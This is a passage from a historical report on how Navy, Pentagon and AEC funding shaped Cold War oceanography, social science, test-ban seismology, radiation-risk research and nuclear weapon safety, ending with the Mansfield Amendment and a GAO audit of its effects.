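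Gravity research therefore supports a modest version of the claim that military money changed what physicists studied. Agencies that funded physics through short contracts tended to pass over this slow and difficult subject, and two private donors, Babson and Bahnson, helped keep it going until the agencies changed their minds. Babson kept close control over the research his foundation pursued, while Bahnson intended from the start to let a physicist work on his own initiative. Peter Higgs went to Bahnson's institute in 1965 to study gravitation but spent his time on symmetry breaking in quantum field theory instead.

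## What did Navy and Pentagon money do to oceanography and the social sciences?

Oceanographers depended on military money at least as heavily as physicists did. Before the Second World War, few Americans made a career of studying the ocean, and most of them worked in shallow water near the coast. After the war, the Navy was their main patron for decades. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that Navy money produced a great deal of knowledge about the ocean but also left large gaps in it. The Pentagon's work with social scientists caused a much bigger public controversy, mainly over one Army project that never got past the planning stage.

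### Why the Navy cared about deep water

Surface fleets needed to know about winds, waves, tides and currents, but the deep sea was irrelevant to most naval officers until submarines began to fight there. Navies find submarines mainly by sound, whose path through the sea depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. The top 50 to 200 metres of the ocean are usually warm, while the deep water is close to freezing. Between them is the thermocline, a layer in which the temperature falls quickly with depth. Sound bends as it crosses this layer, leaving "shadow zones" where a submarine can hide from sonar. The depth at which sound travels most slowly acts as a channel that carries it over great distances. After the war the Navy used this channel for SOSUS, a network of cables and underwater microphones that tracked Soviet submarines, according to *Operational Oceanography* (2022), an excerpt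 from Oreskes's book in *American Scientist*.

These conditions change during the day and with the seasons, so the Navy wanted detailed, regularly updated measurements, as Jouvenet (2022) explains in *L'océan sous surveillance*. It also wanted maps of the sea floor, which affects how sound travels and where crews can salvage a sunken vessel. The other services had similar needs. Doel (2024) writes in *Cold War and Earth Sciences* that officers came to see the natural environment as a space through which bombers, missiles and submarines would pass, and that only physics received more military and government money than the earth sciences.

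Less than a year after the war ended, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts signed a contract with ONR for "military defense oceanography". The staff called it the "basic task". Its stated goal was to increase knowledge of the ocean, but most of the attention went to the dynamics of currents, waves at and below the surface, and the circulation of the deepest water.

### A discovery that Navy needs helped

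Oreskes's best example of a patron helping science is the work of Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons at Woods Hole. Scientists had argued since the nineteenth century about whether wind alone drives ocean currents or whether differences in density matter too. They also wondered why deep water is so cold, even in the tropics. Stommel asked instead how the surface layer stays warm. He suggested that water rises slowly throughout the deep ocean, and that without this upward flow, surface heat would work its way down and there would be no thermocline.

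If water rises nearly everywhere, cold water must sink somewhere to replace it. Earlier measurements suggested that it sinks in two small areas, in the North Atlantic and in the Weddell Sea off Antarctica. Stommel could calculate the horizontal currents from this pattern and the Earth's rotation. The calculated currents included strong deep ones along the western edges of the ocean basins.

Stommel published a sketch of the idea in 1957, then tested it with Arons and Alan Faller in a rotating tank 2.1 metres across. They walled off a wedge to represent an ocean basin, covered it to keep out the wind, and fed in dyed water through slots. A current formed along the western wall in every arrangement they tried. Stommel and Arons published the main mathematical theory in 1960. Observers have found deep western currents in the ocean, but the University of Exeter's *Classic and Historical Papers*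 page now calls the model "at best, only a partial description", probably in part because the water does not rise evenly.

Oreskes argues that the Navy not only paid for this work but also, through its practical problem, directed Stommel's attention to something other oceanographers had mostly ignored. Because of sonar, the thermocline was one of the best-documented features of the ocean by 1945, and it was Stommel's first subject when he joined Woods Hole in 1944. But many of the other oceanographers had the same patron and could use the same kind of data, so the Navy's needs can't be the whole explanation. Arons also remembered a different prompt. He recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Stommel, Henry Melson* that he and Stommel began thinking about deep circulation at about the time of a 1954 meeting, called by the AEC, on dumping civilian nuclear waste at sea. No oceanographer there could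 say confidently what would happen to the waste. The Navy had supplied the measurements and the familiarity with the thermocline, but the question of deep circulation may have owed as much to the AEC.

### A discovery that secrecy may have delayed

Oreskes's main example of harm is plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid moving plates. The Princeton geologist Harry Hess was working on related ideas in the 1930s. During the war he commanded a Navy transport ship and used its echo sounder to chart the Pacific floor, where he discovered flat-topped underwater mountains. He published that discovery, but much other geophysical work during and after the war was classified, according to the abstract of *An Evidentiary and Epistemic Shift*, an earlier chapter by Oreskes.

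The Navy barred scientists from sharing depth measurements with colleagues who lacked a security clearance. Some called this "the Navy's Iron Curtain", according to Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*, which covers a talk by Oreskes. In 1960 Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards. Oreskes says this work was nearly identical to what Hess had been doing in 1938, and that he returned to it only because British colleagues had published related research.

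Other scientists worked around the rules. Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp, at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, drew the Atlantic floor as a landscape of mountains and valleys, which showed its general shape without revealing exact depths. Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), in a review of *Science on a Mission*, explain that oceanographers "degraded" classified data in this way so that they could show it to people without clearance. Foreign scientists couldn't get clearance because the Navy gave it only to American citizens.

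In publicity for a May 2025 lecture, Oreskes claimed that secrecy had delayed plate tectonics by three decades. Milsom replied that the crucial evidence was missing rather than hidden. Much of it came from magnetic stripes in sea-floor rock, and the instruments needed to find them did not exist before the war. A civilian survey first defined the stripes, and the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California paid for its magnetic measurements from his discretionary budget. Many geologists also resisted the idea of moving continents for reasons unrelated to the Navy. Hess also fits Oreskes's claim awkwardly, because he studied depth soundings throughout the 1950s and knew of Tharp's work, according to the Linda Hall Library.

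Milsom's objections make a three-decade delay hard to believe, but a shorter one is plausible because secrecy kept the depth data from most geologists, who were better placed than oceanographers to interpret it. *The Plate Tectonics Revolution* (Morford 2016), Lamont's own history, credits the breakthrough of the 1960s partly to young scientists' access to a wide range of shared data.

### Squid, climate and ships

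Marine life was the clearest gap in Navy-funded oceanography. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed in 1965 to look for giant squid with Alvin, a small research submarine that the Navy funded and Woods Hole operated. The Navy refused. Forty years later, a Japanese team reported the first sighting of a living giant squid in its natural habitat. Oreskes also argues that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s, and that some wanted to.

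A dispute over a later project is more telling than one refused dive, since every funder turns down proposals. As Navy money declined, physical oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the ocean by timing loud pulses of sound across it. Marine biologists and environmental groups feared for whales and other animals, and a Californian court ruled against the oceanographers, who had spent decades putting sound into the sea without having to learn much about what lived there. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the opposition surprised them and how they failed to produce credible evidence in their defence.

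The Navy also influenced research beyond the projects it chose, because it paid for the ships. Scientists with grants from elsewhere still needed a place on a voyage, and the main sponsor's needs determined where it went. Columbus Iselin, a director of Woods Hole, once said that without ONR money he and his colleagues could do little more than explore nearby Buzzards Bay in their smallest boat. His successor, Paul Fye, wrote to the NSF in 1959 that ONR had borne most of the cost of running the ships since the war, except on voyages for applied projects. He said ONR had been generous and had put no restrictions on specific research in physical oceanography, but its funding was too small for Woods Hole to plan its own expeditions freely. Woods Hole's programmes therefore had to rely on applied military projects, and Fye wrote that this reliance had "invariably influenced to some degree the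 direction of the research itself".

The Navy had the same kind of control over the submersible Alvin, which it wanted for deep-sea rescue and salvage. In 1966 Alvin helped recover a hydrogen bomb that fell into the Mediterranean after an American bomber's midair collision. Scientists got little use out of the submersible for the first three years. In the 1970s they took it to an underwater ridge west of the Azores, where they saw an active volcanic landscape instead of the quiet, barren sea floor many had expected.

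### Objections to Oreskes

Oreskes's harshest reviewer is Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who later managed programmes at ONR. He points out that Fye was asking the NSF for money, and so had reason to complain about his existing funder. Briscoe worked down the hall from Stommel and says that nobody in the military ever told him what to do. His memory of ONR matches Conrad's promise in 1946 that scientists would choose their own problems. He accuses Oreskes of treating research as tainted whenever it is useful to its funder, and of blaming funding for harm that classification caused.

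Much of this is fair, especially the point about classification, since the Navy could have paid for the same surveys and published the results. But Briscoe also says that a funder has to narrow its scope somehow, and that the Navy did so by choosing broad areas "like physical oceanography and geophysics". This concedes most of what Oreskes's argument requires, because Stommel could have been entirely free to choose his problems while a marine biologist at the same institution had trouble finding money for a ship.

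Weir (2017), in *The Navy, Science, and Professional History*, also portrays scientists as having more freedom to act. Weir, a historian who has worked for the Navy and for an intelligence agency, interviewed the two men who ran ONR's ocean funding in the 1950s and 1960s. They recalled making up the rules as they went along and, like Piore, relying on people they knew from the war. These were laboratory directors whom they trusted to serve both science and the Navy. Weir cites a similar argument about seismology. He is especially critical of the sociologist Chandra Mukerji, whose *A Fragile Power* (1989) describes oceanographers as a reserve workforce kept by the state. Allyn Vine, the scientist behind Alvin, told Weir that he did not recognise the world she describes. But Weir accepts that marine biology suffered from a lack of funding after the war.

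He also complains that an article Oreskes published in 2003 made no use of ONR's main records. In her book she explains that studying the military side in detail would have required her to get a security clearance and let the military review what she wrote. Weir had already argued that most of the useful ONR papers on oceanography were no longer restricted. If he is right, Oreskes could have tested her account of the Navy's motives more directly.

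Weir and Briscoe rely heavily on scientists' memories, which can be misleading. A common joke was that oceanographers "painted their projects blue", meaning they made pure science look useful to the Navy. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white afterwards, by leaving out the military reasons for the work. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that when one patron dominates a field, scientists' accounts of their motives become unreliable. Letters to funders are no more reliable, as Briscoe says of Fye's.

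Jouvenet asks how far a study of three American institutions can support conclusions about the whole field. Hamblin (2014) offers a rival explanation for the emphasis on physics. Scandinavian scientists at Bergen had developed a mathematical approach to currents before the war, along with their own ideas about which questions were worth asking. American oceanographers might therefore have favoured physics over biology even with a civilian patron, though probably by a smaller margin.

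### The Pentagon and the social sciences

Social scientists approached the Pentagon from a weaker position. Conservative politicians suspected them of promoting socialism, and many natural scientists doubted that their work was science. The historian Mark Solovey argues in *Shaky Foundations* (2013) that this made them eager to please their new postwar patrons. The armed services paid for research on training, leadership, propaganda and the design of equipment that was easy to operate. According to Solovey, the services favoured work that promised to help officials manage people and that imitated the natural sciences by using measurement and formal models and claiming to be neutral about values. The psychologist Charles Bray expressed this ambition in the title of a 1962 article, "Toward a Technology of Human Behavior for Defense Use".

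Solovey's claim is therefore about methods as well as topics. But he finds the same preferences at the Ford Foundation and the NSF, so it is hard to say how much of the change the military caused. Social scientists had also been trying to make their work more quantitative since well before the war.

Project Camelot brought these arguments into public view. The Army began planning it in 1964 through the Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded research centre at American University in Washington. A letter to scholars that December said the aim was to find out whether a general model of society could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz reprinted the letter in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (1967). The Army expected to spend about $1.5 million a year for three or four years,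 an enormous sum for social science.

The researchers planned to compare past revolutions and insurgencies, do field studies in several countries, and combine the findings in a model. They intended to use it to estimate a country's risk of "internal war" and to identify what its government could do to prevent it. The project was unclassified, and its organisers hoped to recruit well-known academics.

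Project Camelot was cancelled after Chileans learned that the US Army was funding it. In the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, approached scholars in Santiago about the project but concealed the Army's role. The organisers had separately invited Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching there. He declined and showed Chilean colleagues his invitation, which revealed the source of the funding. The United States had just sent troops to the Dominican Republic, so a US Army study of Latin American revolutions looked like preparation for another intervention. Chilean newspapers and legislators denounced it. The American ambassador, who had known nothing about the project, protested to Washington, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it on 8 July 1965. In August President Johnson told the State Department to review government-sponsored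 research abroad for possible damage to foreign relations.

Horowitz found that many of the participants had felt free, and some had hoped to educate the Army. He thought the problem was the question they had accepted. The design treated revolution as a disorder for governments to prevent, and barely covered when a revolution might be justified or how American policy contributed to one. He also disliked how the project ended, because officials cancelled it to avoid diplomatic embarrassment and not because the research was poor.

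The Pentagon kept funding social research, including ARPA's behavioural-science projects. The historian Joy Rohde argues in *Armed with Expertise* (2013) that university protests helped push much of this work into private contract firms, where other scholars had less chance to see or criticise it.

### Questions, methods or scale?

Military money greatly expanded oceanography and shifted the balance of questions it studied. Even Weir agrees that marine biology lost out. The Navy exerted this influence mostly by choosing which branches of the field to fund, and scientists within physical oceanography seem to have had a good deal of freedom. Better ships and instruments changed their methods, but the Navy did not change what counted as a good explanation. Stommel's theory, for example, predicted currents that other people could look for.

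The Army influenced the research question in Project Camelot. It wanted to know how governments could prevent internal war, and social scientists designed the study around that. The evidence that military funding influenced methods is weaker, because civilian patrons also wanted formal models. We can't tell from Camelot whether Army money would have changed the researchers' conclusions, because McNamara cancelled the project before they reached any.

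## What happened when security agencies paid for research on nuclear dangers?

The Defense Department and the AEC paid scientists to find out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests, how many people radiation would kill, and whether a bomb could go off by accident. Some possible answers would have counted against the agencies' own policies, which makes this work the closest historical parallel to AI safety research funded by security bodies. By contrast, when the Navy paid oceanographers to study how sound travels in deep water, few possible answers would have embarrassed it.

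### Could anyone detect an underground test?

In the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests led to public pressure for a ban. In September 1957, the United States carried out Rainier, the first nuclear explosion to stay fully contained underground, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). A contained explosion leaves no debris in the air, so other countries can detect it from a distance only by its seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. A ban on all tests therefore depended on seismology, which was a small field. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

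In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design a system for monitoring nuclear tests. Rainier was the only underground nuclear test they had data from. They settled on 160 to 170 land stations, which the British delegation thought could identify 90 percent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that, based on new tests in Nevada, the system would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons.

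Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated both the stations' ability to detect small events and the signal from an explosion of a given size. All three errors made a nuclear test ban look harder to police, and the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission both opposed a ban.

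This looks like a sponsor getting the answer it wanted, but the Soviet scientists were no more detached. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a second technical meeting in late 1959, where the two delegations argued over recordings of the same Nevada explosions. Each fitted a formula relating an explosion's yield in kilotons (Y) to its seismic magnitude (M):

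| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year at least that strong, worldwide | 25,000 | 7,400, later 3,000 |

The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. They also wanted to drop two Californian stations with unusually low readings. The Americans used all the readings, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused the Soviet side of distorting the numbers. Both positions were defensible with so little data. A formula for the Nevada site published in 1981, which Richards and Zavales quote, gives a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' estimates, so each had erred in the direction that suited its government.

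Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported arms control, is a partial exception. At the same meeting he helped present a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which might reduce the signal by a factor of 300. An expert panel had already suggested that a factor of ten was more realistic, and later experiments with chemical explosives also pointed to a figure below 300. The theory weakened the case for the test ban Bethe wanted, so he was evidently willing to argue against his own political preference, though he was still arguing on his government's side.

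### Vela Uniform

That panel, led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, had reported to the White House in March 1959. It recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, more than 25 times what the field had been getting. The Defense Department agreed and in September gave the job to ARPA, whose Vela programme included seismic research, called Vela Uniform, and satellites to detect tests in space and the atmosphere. The Pentagon had spent $202 million on seismology by 1970, including building and running large groups of instruments, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

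ARPA chose the broad questions, which were how to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes, and locate them well enough for inspectors to visit the site. The Air Force managed much of the work for ARPA. University seismologists still had plenty of freedom in their research, because telling explosions from earthquakes required understanding how earthquakes start and how seismic waves pass through the Earth.

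The programme's most useful product for other scientists was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, installed the first station in 1961 and had installed 52 by the next year. The network eventually had between 115 and 125 stations, mostly outside the United States. Every station had the same instruments, and a microfilming system let researchers elsewhere study the records. The National Academies call it the world's most widely used network for seismological research, popular with both American and foreign investigators.

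According to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, the United States told host countries that the network would advance basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The stated purpose was also real, since most of the scientists who used the records probably had no interest in bombs.

The network came into use just as geologists were arguing over Hess's theory of sea-floor spreading. With it, seismologists located many more earthquakes than before, and the resulting maps showed that earthquakes cluster in narrow belts, now known to be the edges of plates. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* credits these maps with helping to lay the foundation for plate tectonics.

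A method from the Geneva talks for telling explosions from earthquakes also helped test the theory of sea-floor spreading. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it first moves up at some stations and down at others, and the pattern shows which way the fault slipped. In 1967 Lynn Sykes, at the Lamont observatory, used these patterns to show that faults across the mid-ocean ridges slip in the direction that sea-floor spreading predicts. This required reliable instruments, because a station with two wires crossed would record upward movement as downward.

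The Pentagon's Vela Uniform program helped to confirm plate tectonics with open earthquake data, while the Navy was restricting the depth soundings that geologists also wanted. Military funding did not require secrecy in either case, and officials decided how much to release. Openness made sense for Vela Uniform because the United States wanted other countries to host the seismic stations and accept their results.

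Even so, important information didn't reach everyone who needed it. Six stations in the new network and one in Sweden recorded the Soviet Union's first underground test, in October 1961. Analysts apparently identified it as nuclear, but few lists of Soviet tests included it until the 1980s. When the AEC announced a larger Soviet test in February 1962, supporters of a ban praised the quick detection without knowing that seismologists had already detected the earlier test. Jack Ruina, who directed ARPA at the time, later regretted that the agency had not insisted on opening the data to more people. He also thought it had argued for an underground ban no harder than the Air Force would allow.

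### When the results favoured a ban

By 1962 Vela Uniform had begun to weaken the Pentagon's technical case against a test ban. Earlier estimates had put about 100 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, a level American experts then equated with 19 or 20 kilotons. Better data lowered the estimate to about 40. Instruments in deep boreholes also picked up signals much more clearly. In response, the United States demanded fewer on-site inspections, and nothing suggests that ARPA tried to suppress the results.

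Better seismology did not produce a full ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Richards and Zavales argue that by the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments nevertheless carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over about thirty years, and did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996. Richards has spent much of his career on test monitoring, so he may give seismology more weight than politicians did. Better seismology could not remove two obstacles to a full ban. The Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the 1963 treaty conditional on continued underground testing.

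A similar argument arose over a later treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The same explosion produces a stronger signal at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada because the rock is different. By the formulas in Richards and Zavales, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have looked like one of more than 450 kilotons to anyone using the Nevada formula. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), between 1982 and 1990 the two countries renegotiated how to verify the treaty, and attitudes towards Soviet compliance changed.

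Seismologists outside government could challenge officials on this point because they could publish. A Lamont scientist interviewed for Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* first studied natural earthquakes, moved gradually into monitoring, and took part in at least five congressional hearings. Publishing didn't guarantee that anyone would listen. According to its announcement, a talk by Richards at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026) would cover what happens when policymakers are "hostile to a conclusion strongly held by the technical community".

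The growth in funding did not last. In the National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969), a committee of seismologists sponsored partly by ARPA warned that changes to Vela Uniform were sharply reducing support for basic research. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, not adjusted for inflation. The cuts seem to have happened because ARPA had already built its most expensive instruments and many officials thought the technical work was nearly done, rather than as punishment. But they left the field in trouble, because it had grown to meet ARPA's needs and ARPA now needed less research.

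### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limit

The AEC had a more direct conflict of interest. It built and tested nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, and paid for much of the research on how radiation affects people. Many critics called its February 1955 report on fallout a biased justification for testing. Its announcements on detection could also be unreliable. The AEC first said that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away, then changed the figure to about 2,300 miles after scientists protested.

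In 1963 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, recruited John Gofman, a physician and biophysicist, to direct biomedical research on radiation at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Gofman remembered Seaborg assuring him that the AEC wanted only the truth. The AEC set the general subject, which included fallout and the effects of Plowshare, a plan to use nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as digging canals, but Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin seem to have had considerable freedom in how they studied it.

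In October 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin presented a paper on the federal limit for radiation from peaceful nuclear activities. The limit allowed the population an average of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or about 5 rads over 30 years. They estimated that each rad raises a person's risk of cancer by about 1 percent, so exposure at the limit would raise it by about 5 percent. Cancer was killing a little over 300,000 Americans a year, so they estimated roughly 16,000 extra cases annually. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level. A later worst-case calculation doubled the figure to 32,000 deaths a year.

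These numbers assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and that everyone in the country receives the maximum permitted dose. Scientists still argue about whether the first assumption holds at low doses. The AEC and its supporters objected mainly to the second, because real exposures from reactors were a small fraction of the limit and nobody expected them to approach it. They were right about the exposures, but Gofman and Tamplin pointed out that if the industry didn't need such a high limit, it would lose little by accepting a lower one.

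Later official estimates were closer to Gofman and Tamplin's than the AEC's reaction would suggest. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1972 that exposure at the limit could cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely 6,000, and that the limit was higher than it needed to be. The Academy's 2006 risk estimates imply a higher toll. They put the extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a dose of 10 rads at about 0.57 percent, which would mean about 19,000 deaths for each year that 200 million people received 0.17 rads each. Judged by the 2006 estimates, Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate looks reasonable, but their estimate of 32,000 looks too high.

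The AEC did not stop Gofman and Tamplin from publishing or from taking their case to Congress and scientific meetings, but they lost staff and money. The Nation's sympathetic profile, *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, reports that the AEC removed funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff, which it dates to 1972, and later threatened the $250,000 that paid for Gofman's cancer research. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute to replace the money, was turned down, and went back to Berkeley. The magazine calls this a blacklist across the federal government, but one rejected application is weak evidence for that.

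The Department of Energy's *Roadmap to the Project* attributes Gofman's frequent conflicts with the AEC to his outspoken style as well as his views, and refers readers to a conflicting account by John Totter, a biochemist who ran the AEC's biology and medicine division. Gofman had also gone well beyond estimating a risk, calling for a five-year halt to new nuclear plants and describing the licensing of one as "licensing random premeditated murder". An agency could reasonably doubt that someone who said this would run its research programme impartially. It is harder to justify taking nearly all of Tamplin's staff on these grounds, and other scientists at the AEC's laboratories almost certainly saw that they could lose their own staff if they criticised the agency.

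The AEC meanwhile moved towards the policy Gofman and Tamplin had recommended. In 1971 it proposed design rules to limit exposure at the boundary of an ordinary nuclear plant to about 5 millirems a year, roughly a thirtieth of the average allowed by the general limit. The two men were probably part of the reason, along with growing public opposition to nuclear power.

### The safety of the bombs

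Sandia, an AEC laboratory in New Mexico, designed the electrical and mechanical parts of nuclear weapons, so its engineers had to worry about accidental detonation. In early weapons, crews could keep the nuclear core separate until they needed it. Later weapons were sealed with the core inside, so a fire or crash could involve a complete bomb. From the late 1950s, the Air Force kept many of these weapons on bombers ready for immediate use, including some in flight.

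When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to detonate. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material but caused no nuclear explosion.

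In 1968 officials set a safety standard for new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Sandia spent the next four years working out how to meet the standard. Its engineers burned and crushed components, and found that heat could char a circuit board so that it carried current along paths the designers had not intended. They could not predict what an older weapon would do in a fire, so they could not show that it met the standard.

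Their solution was called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. A barrier isolates the circuits that fire the weapon. The way through it is by "strong links", switches that open only for a complicated signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier are "weak links", parts that a fire will destroy before the strong links fail, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains that such passive features let designers claim odds of one in a million or one in a billion without underground tests. Nobody could confirm those odds by testing bombs in accidents, so the claim rests on the physical argument.

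New weapons got these features from the late 1970s, but older ones remained a safety problem. In late 1974 G. A. Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the general in charge of military applications at the AEC about the safety of the aircraft-delivered weapons already in the stockpile. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the letter. Bob Peurifoy and other Sandia engineers spent years urging officials to modify or retire these weapons, but the Air Force kept some that did not meet the 1968 standard on alert until 1990.

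The services had reasons for the delay. None of the accidents had produced even a partial nuclear explosion, and the Air Force had stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert in 1968, which removed much of the danger. Modifying old weapons cost money that could go to new ones, and many of the old ones would eventually be retired anyway. Commanders worried that an extra safety device might stop a bomb from working in a war. These arguments could justify a delay of a few years, but they are less convincing for a delay of 16, especially since the Air Force could have taken the weapons off alert without modifying them.

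Once officials had set the standard, Sandia's engineers had a good deal of say over their own research, and Peurifoy kept his job and rose to vice president. But they couldn't publish. Fowler's letter cites secret documents, and even *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history written without classified material, was marked "Official Use Only". Gofman and Tamplin could take an unwelcome estimate to newspapers and Congress, though they lost their funding for it. The Sandia engineers kept their funding but had to persuade the same small group of officials who had already put them off.

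Congress eventually brought in outsiders. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee had three physicists with security clearances review the safety of the nuclear stockpile. One of them was Charles Townes, the inventor of the maser. Their public report that December called for further safety improvements, including wider use of explosives that are less likely to go off in a crash or fire.

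## What did the Mansfield Amendment change?

In November 1969 Congress tried to limit the research that the Pentagon could pay for. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) authorised military spending for the 1970 fiscal year, which ran from July 1969 to June 1970, including about $7.2 billion for research, development and testing. Section 203, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Pentagon from spending this money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section was a single sentence and did not define any of its terms.

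### Mansfield's aim and the Pentagon's reply

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought university scientists depended too much on the armed services. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reports that he cited Pentagon plans to spend $311 million in fiscal 1970 on the kind of basic research universities traditionally do, compared with $277 million from NSF. Mansfield wanted the Pentagon's academic funding to fall to no more than 25 percent of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971. He left it to the President and Congress to decide whether NSF should make up the difference, and said a smaller total "would not be a national calamity".

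By Mansfield's figures, this was an ambitious goal. The Pentagon would have had to give up about $193 million a year if NSF had replaced every dollar, or about $242 million if NSF's funding had stayed the same.

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, at first treated the clause as a formality. His office wrote to Senator J. William Fulbright that the Pentagon had long supported only relevant research and that Foster expected no new type of review. Mansfield replied angrily that Congress does not enact "futile gestures". David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, then promised to comply. On 2 December he ordered project managers to write a statement for each project explaining how it served a military function, and to end any that did not. Packard also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the doubtful cases, but it did not want to judge projects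 on their military relevance rather than their scientific merit.

Foster gave Mansfield a fuller answer two days later. He disputed the $311 million figure, saying it included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified. He also rejected Mansfield's suggestion that NSF could fund the research the Pentagon needed. He argued that Pentagon staff had to stay in direct contact with scientists to spot useful results early and adjust their programmes. He said NSF's staff could do the same only by attending military briefings and visiting military laboratories; otherwise they would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman".

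*Public Law 90-407* (1968) already let NSF support research at the Defense Secretary's request, but only if he transferred the money and the work was unclassified. This arrangement could have covered most open university research. Foster's argument is strongest for subjects like sensors and high-temperature materials, where a laboratory result might soon affect a weapon. It is much weaker for pure mathematics, some of which the Army had supported for 15 years without its own laboratories finding a use for it.

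### A rule from 1954

Section 203 was stricter than earlier policy but not entirely new. An executive order of March 1954 had made NSF increasingly responsible for general-purpose basic research and told other agencies to keep to areas closely related to their missions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Air Force's main office for university research had followed this order. Its report, *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, quotes the office's official history, which says the office carried on as before and solved the problem by "a skillful exercise in semantics".

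In the late 1960s the Air Force office was supporting about 1,200 projects, which had cost or would cost $285 million. Auditors examined 46 of them, including 24 that the office classed as "pioneering", which meant that the researchers could work without much concern for whether the results would be useful. The auditors also found two astrophysics projects that had come to the Air Force after NSF turned them down for lack of money. One was a balloon experiment to measure gamma rays from the remains of exploded stars, to which the Air Force later committed more than $600,000. The Air Force was thus paying for some of the general science that the 1954 order had assigned to NSF, partly because NSF couldn't afford it.

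### What the auditors found

Mansfield asked GAO in April 1970 to find out how the Pentagon had applied his clause. By then the services and defence agencies had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, dated 23 June 1970, gives the results:

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Disqualified projects with 1970 money | 1970 money in those projects |
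|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | 14 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) | 72 | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 (6.5%) | 220 | $8.8 million |

The $8.8 million in disqualified projects was about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of it was for projects that the services had already funded or were doing in their own laboratories, so they cancelled only $2.2 million in planned spending. The Navy let 157 of its 219 disqualified projects run until their contracts expired.

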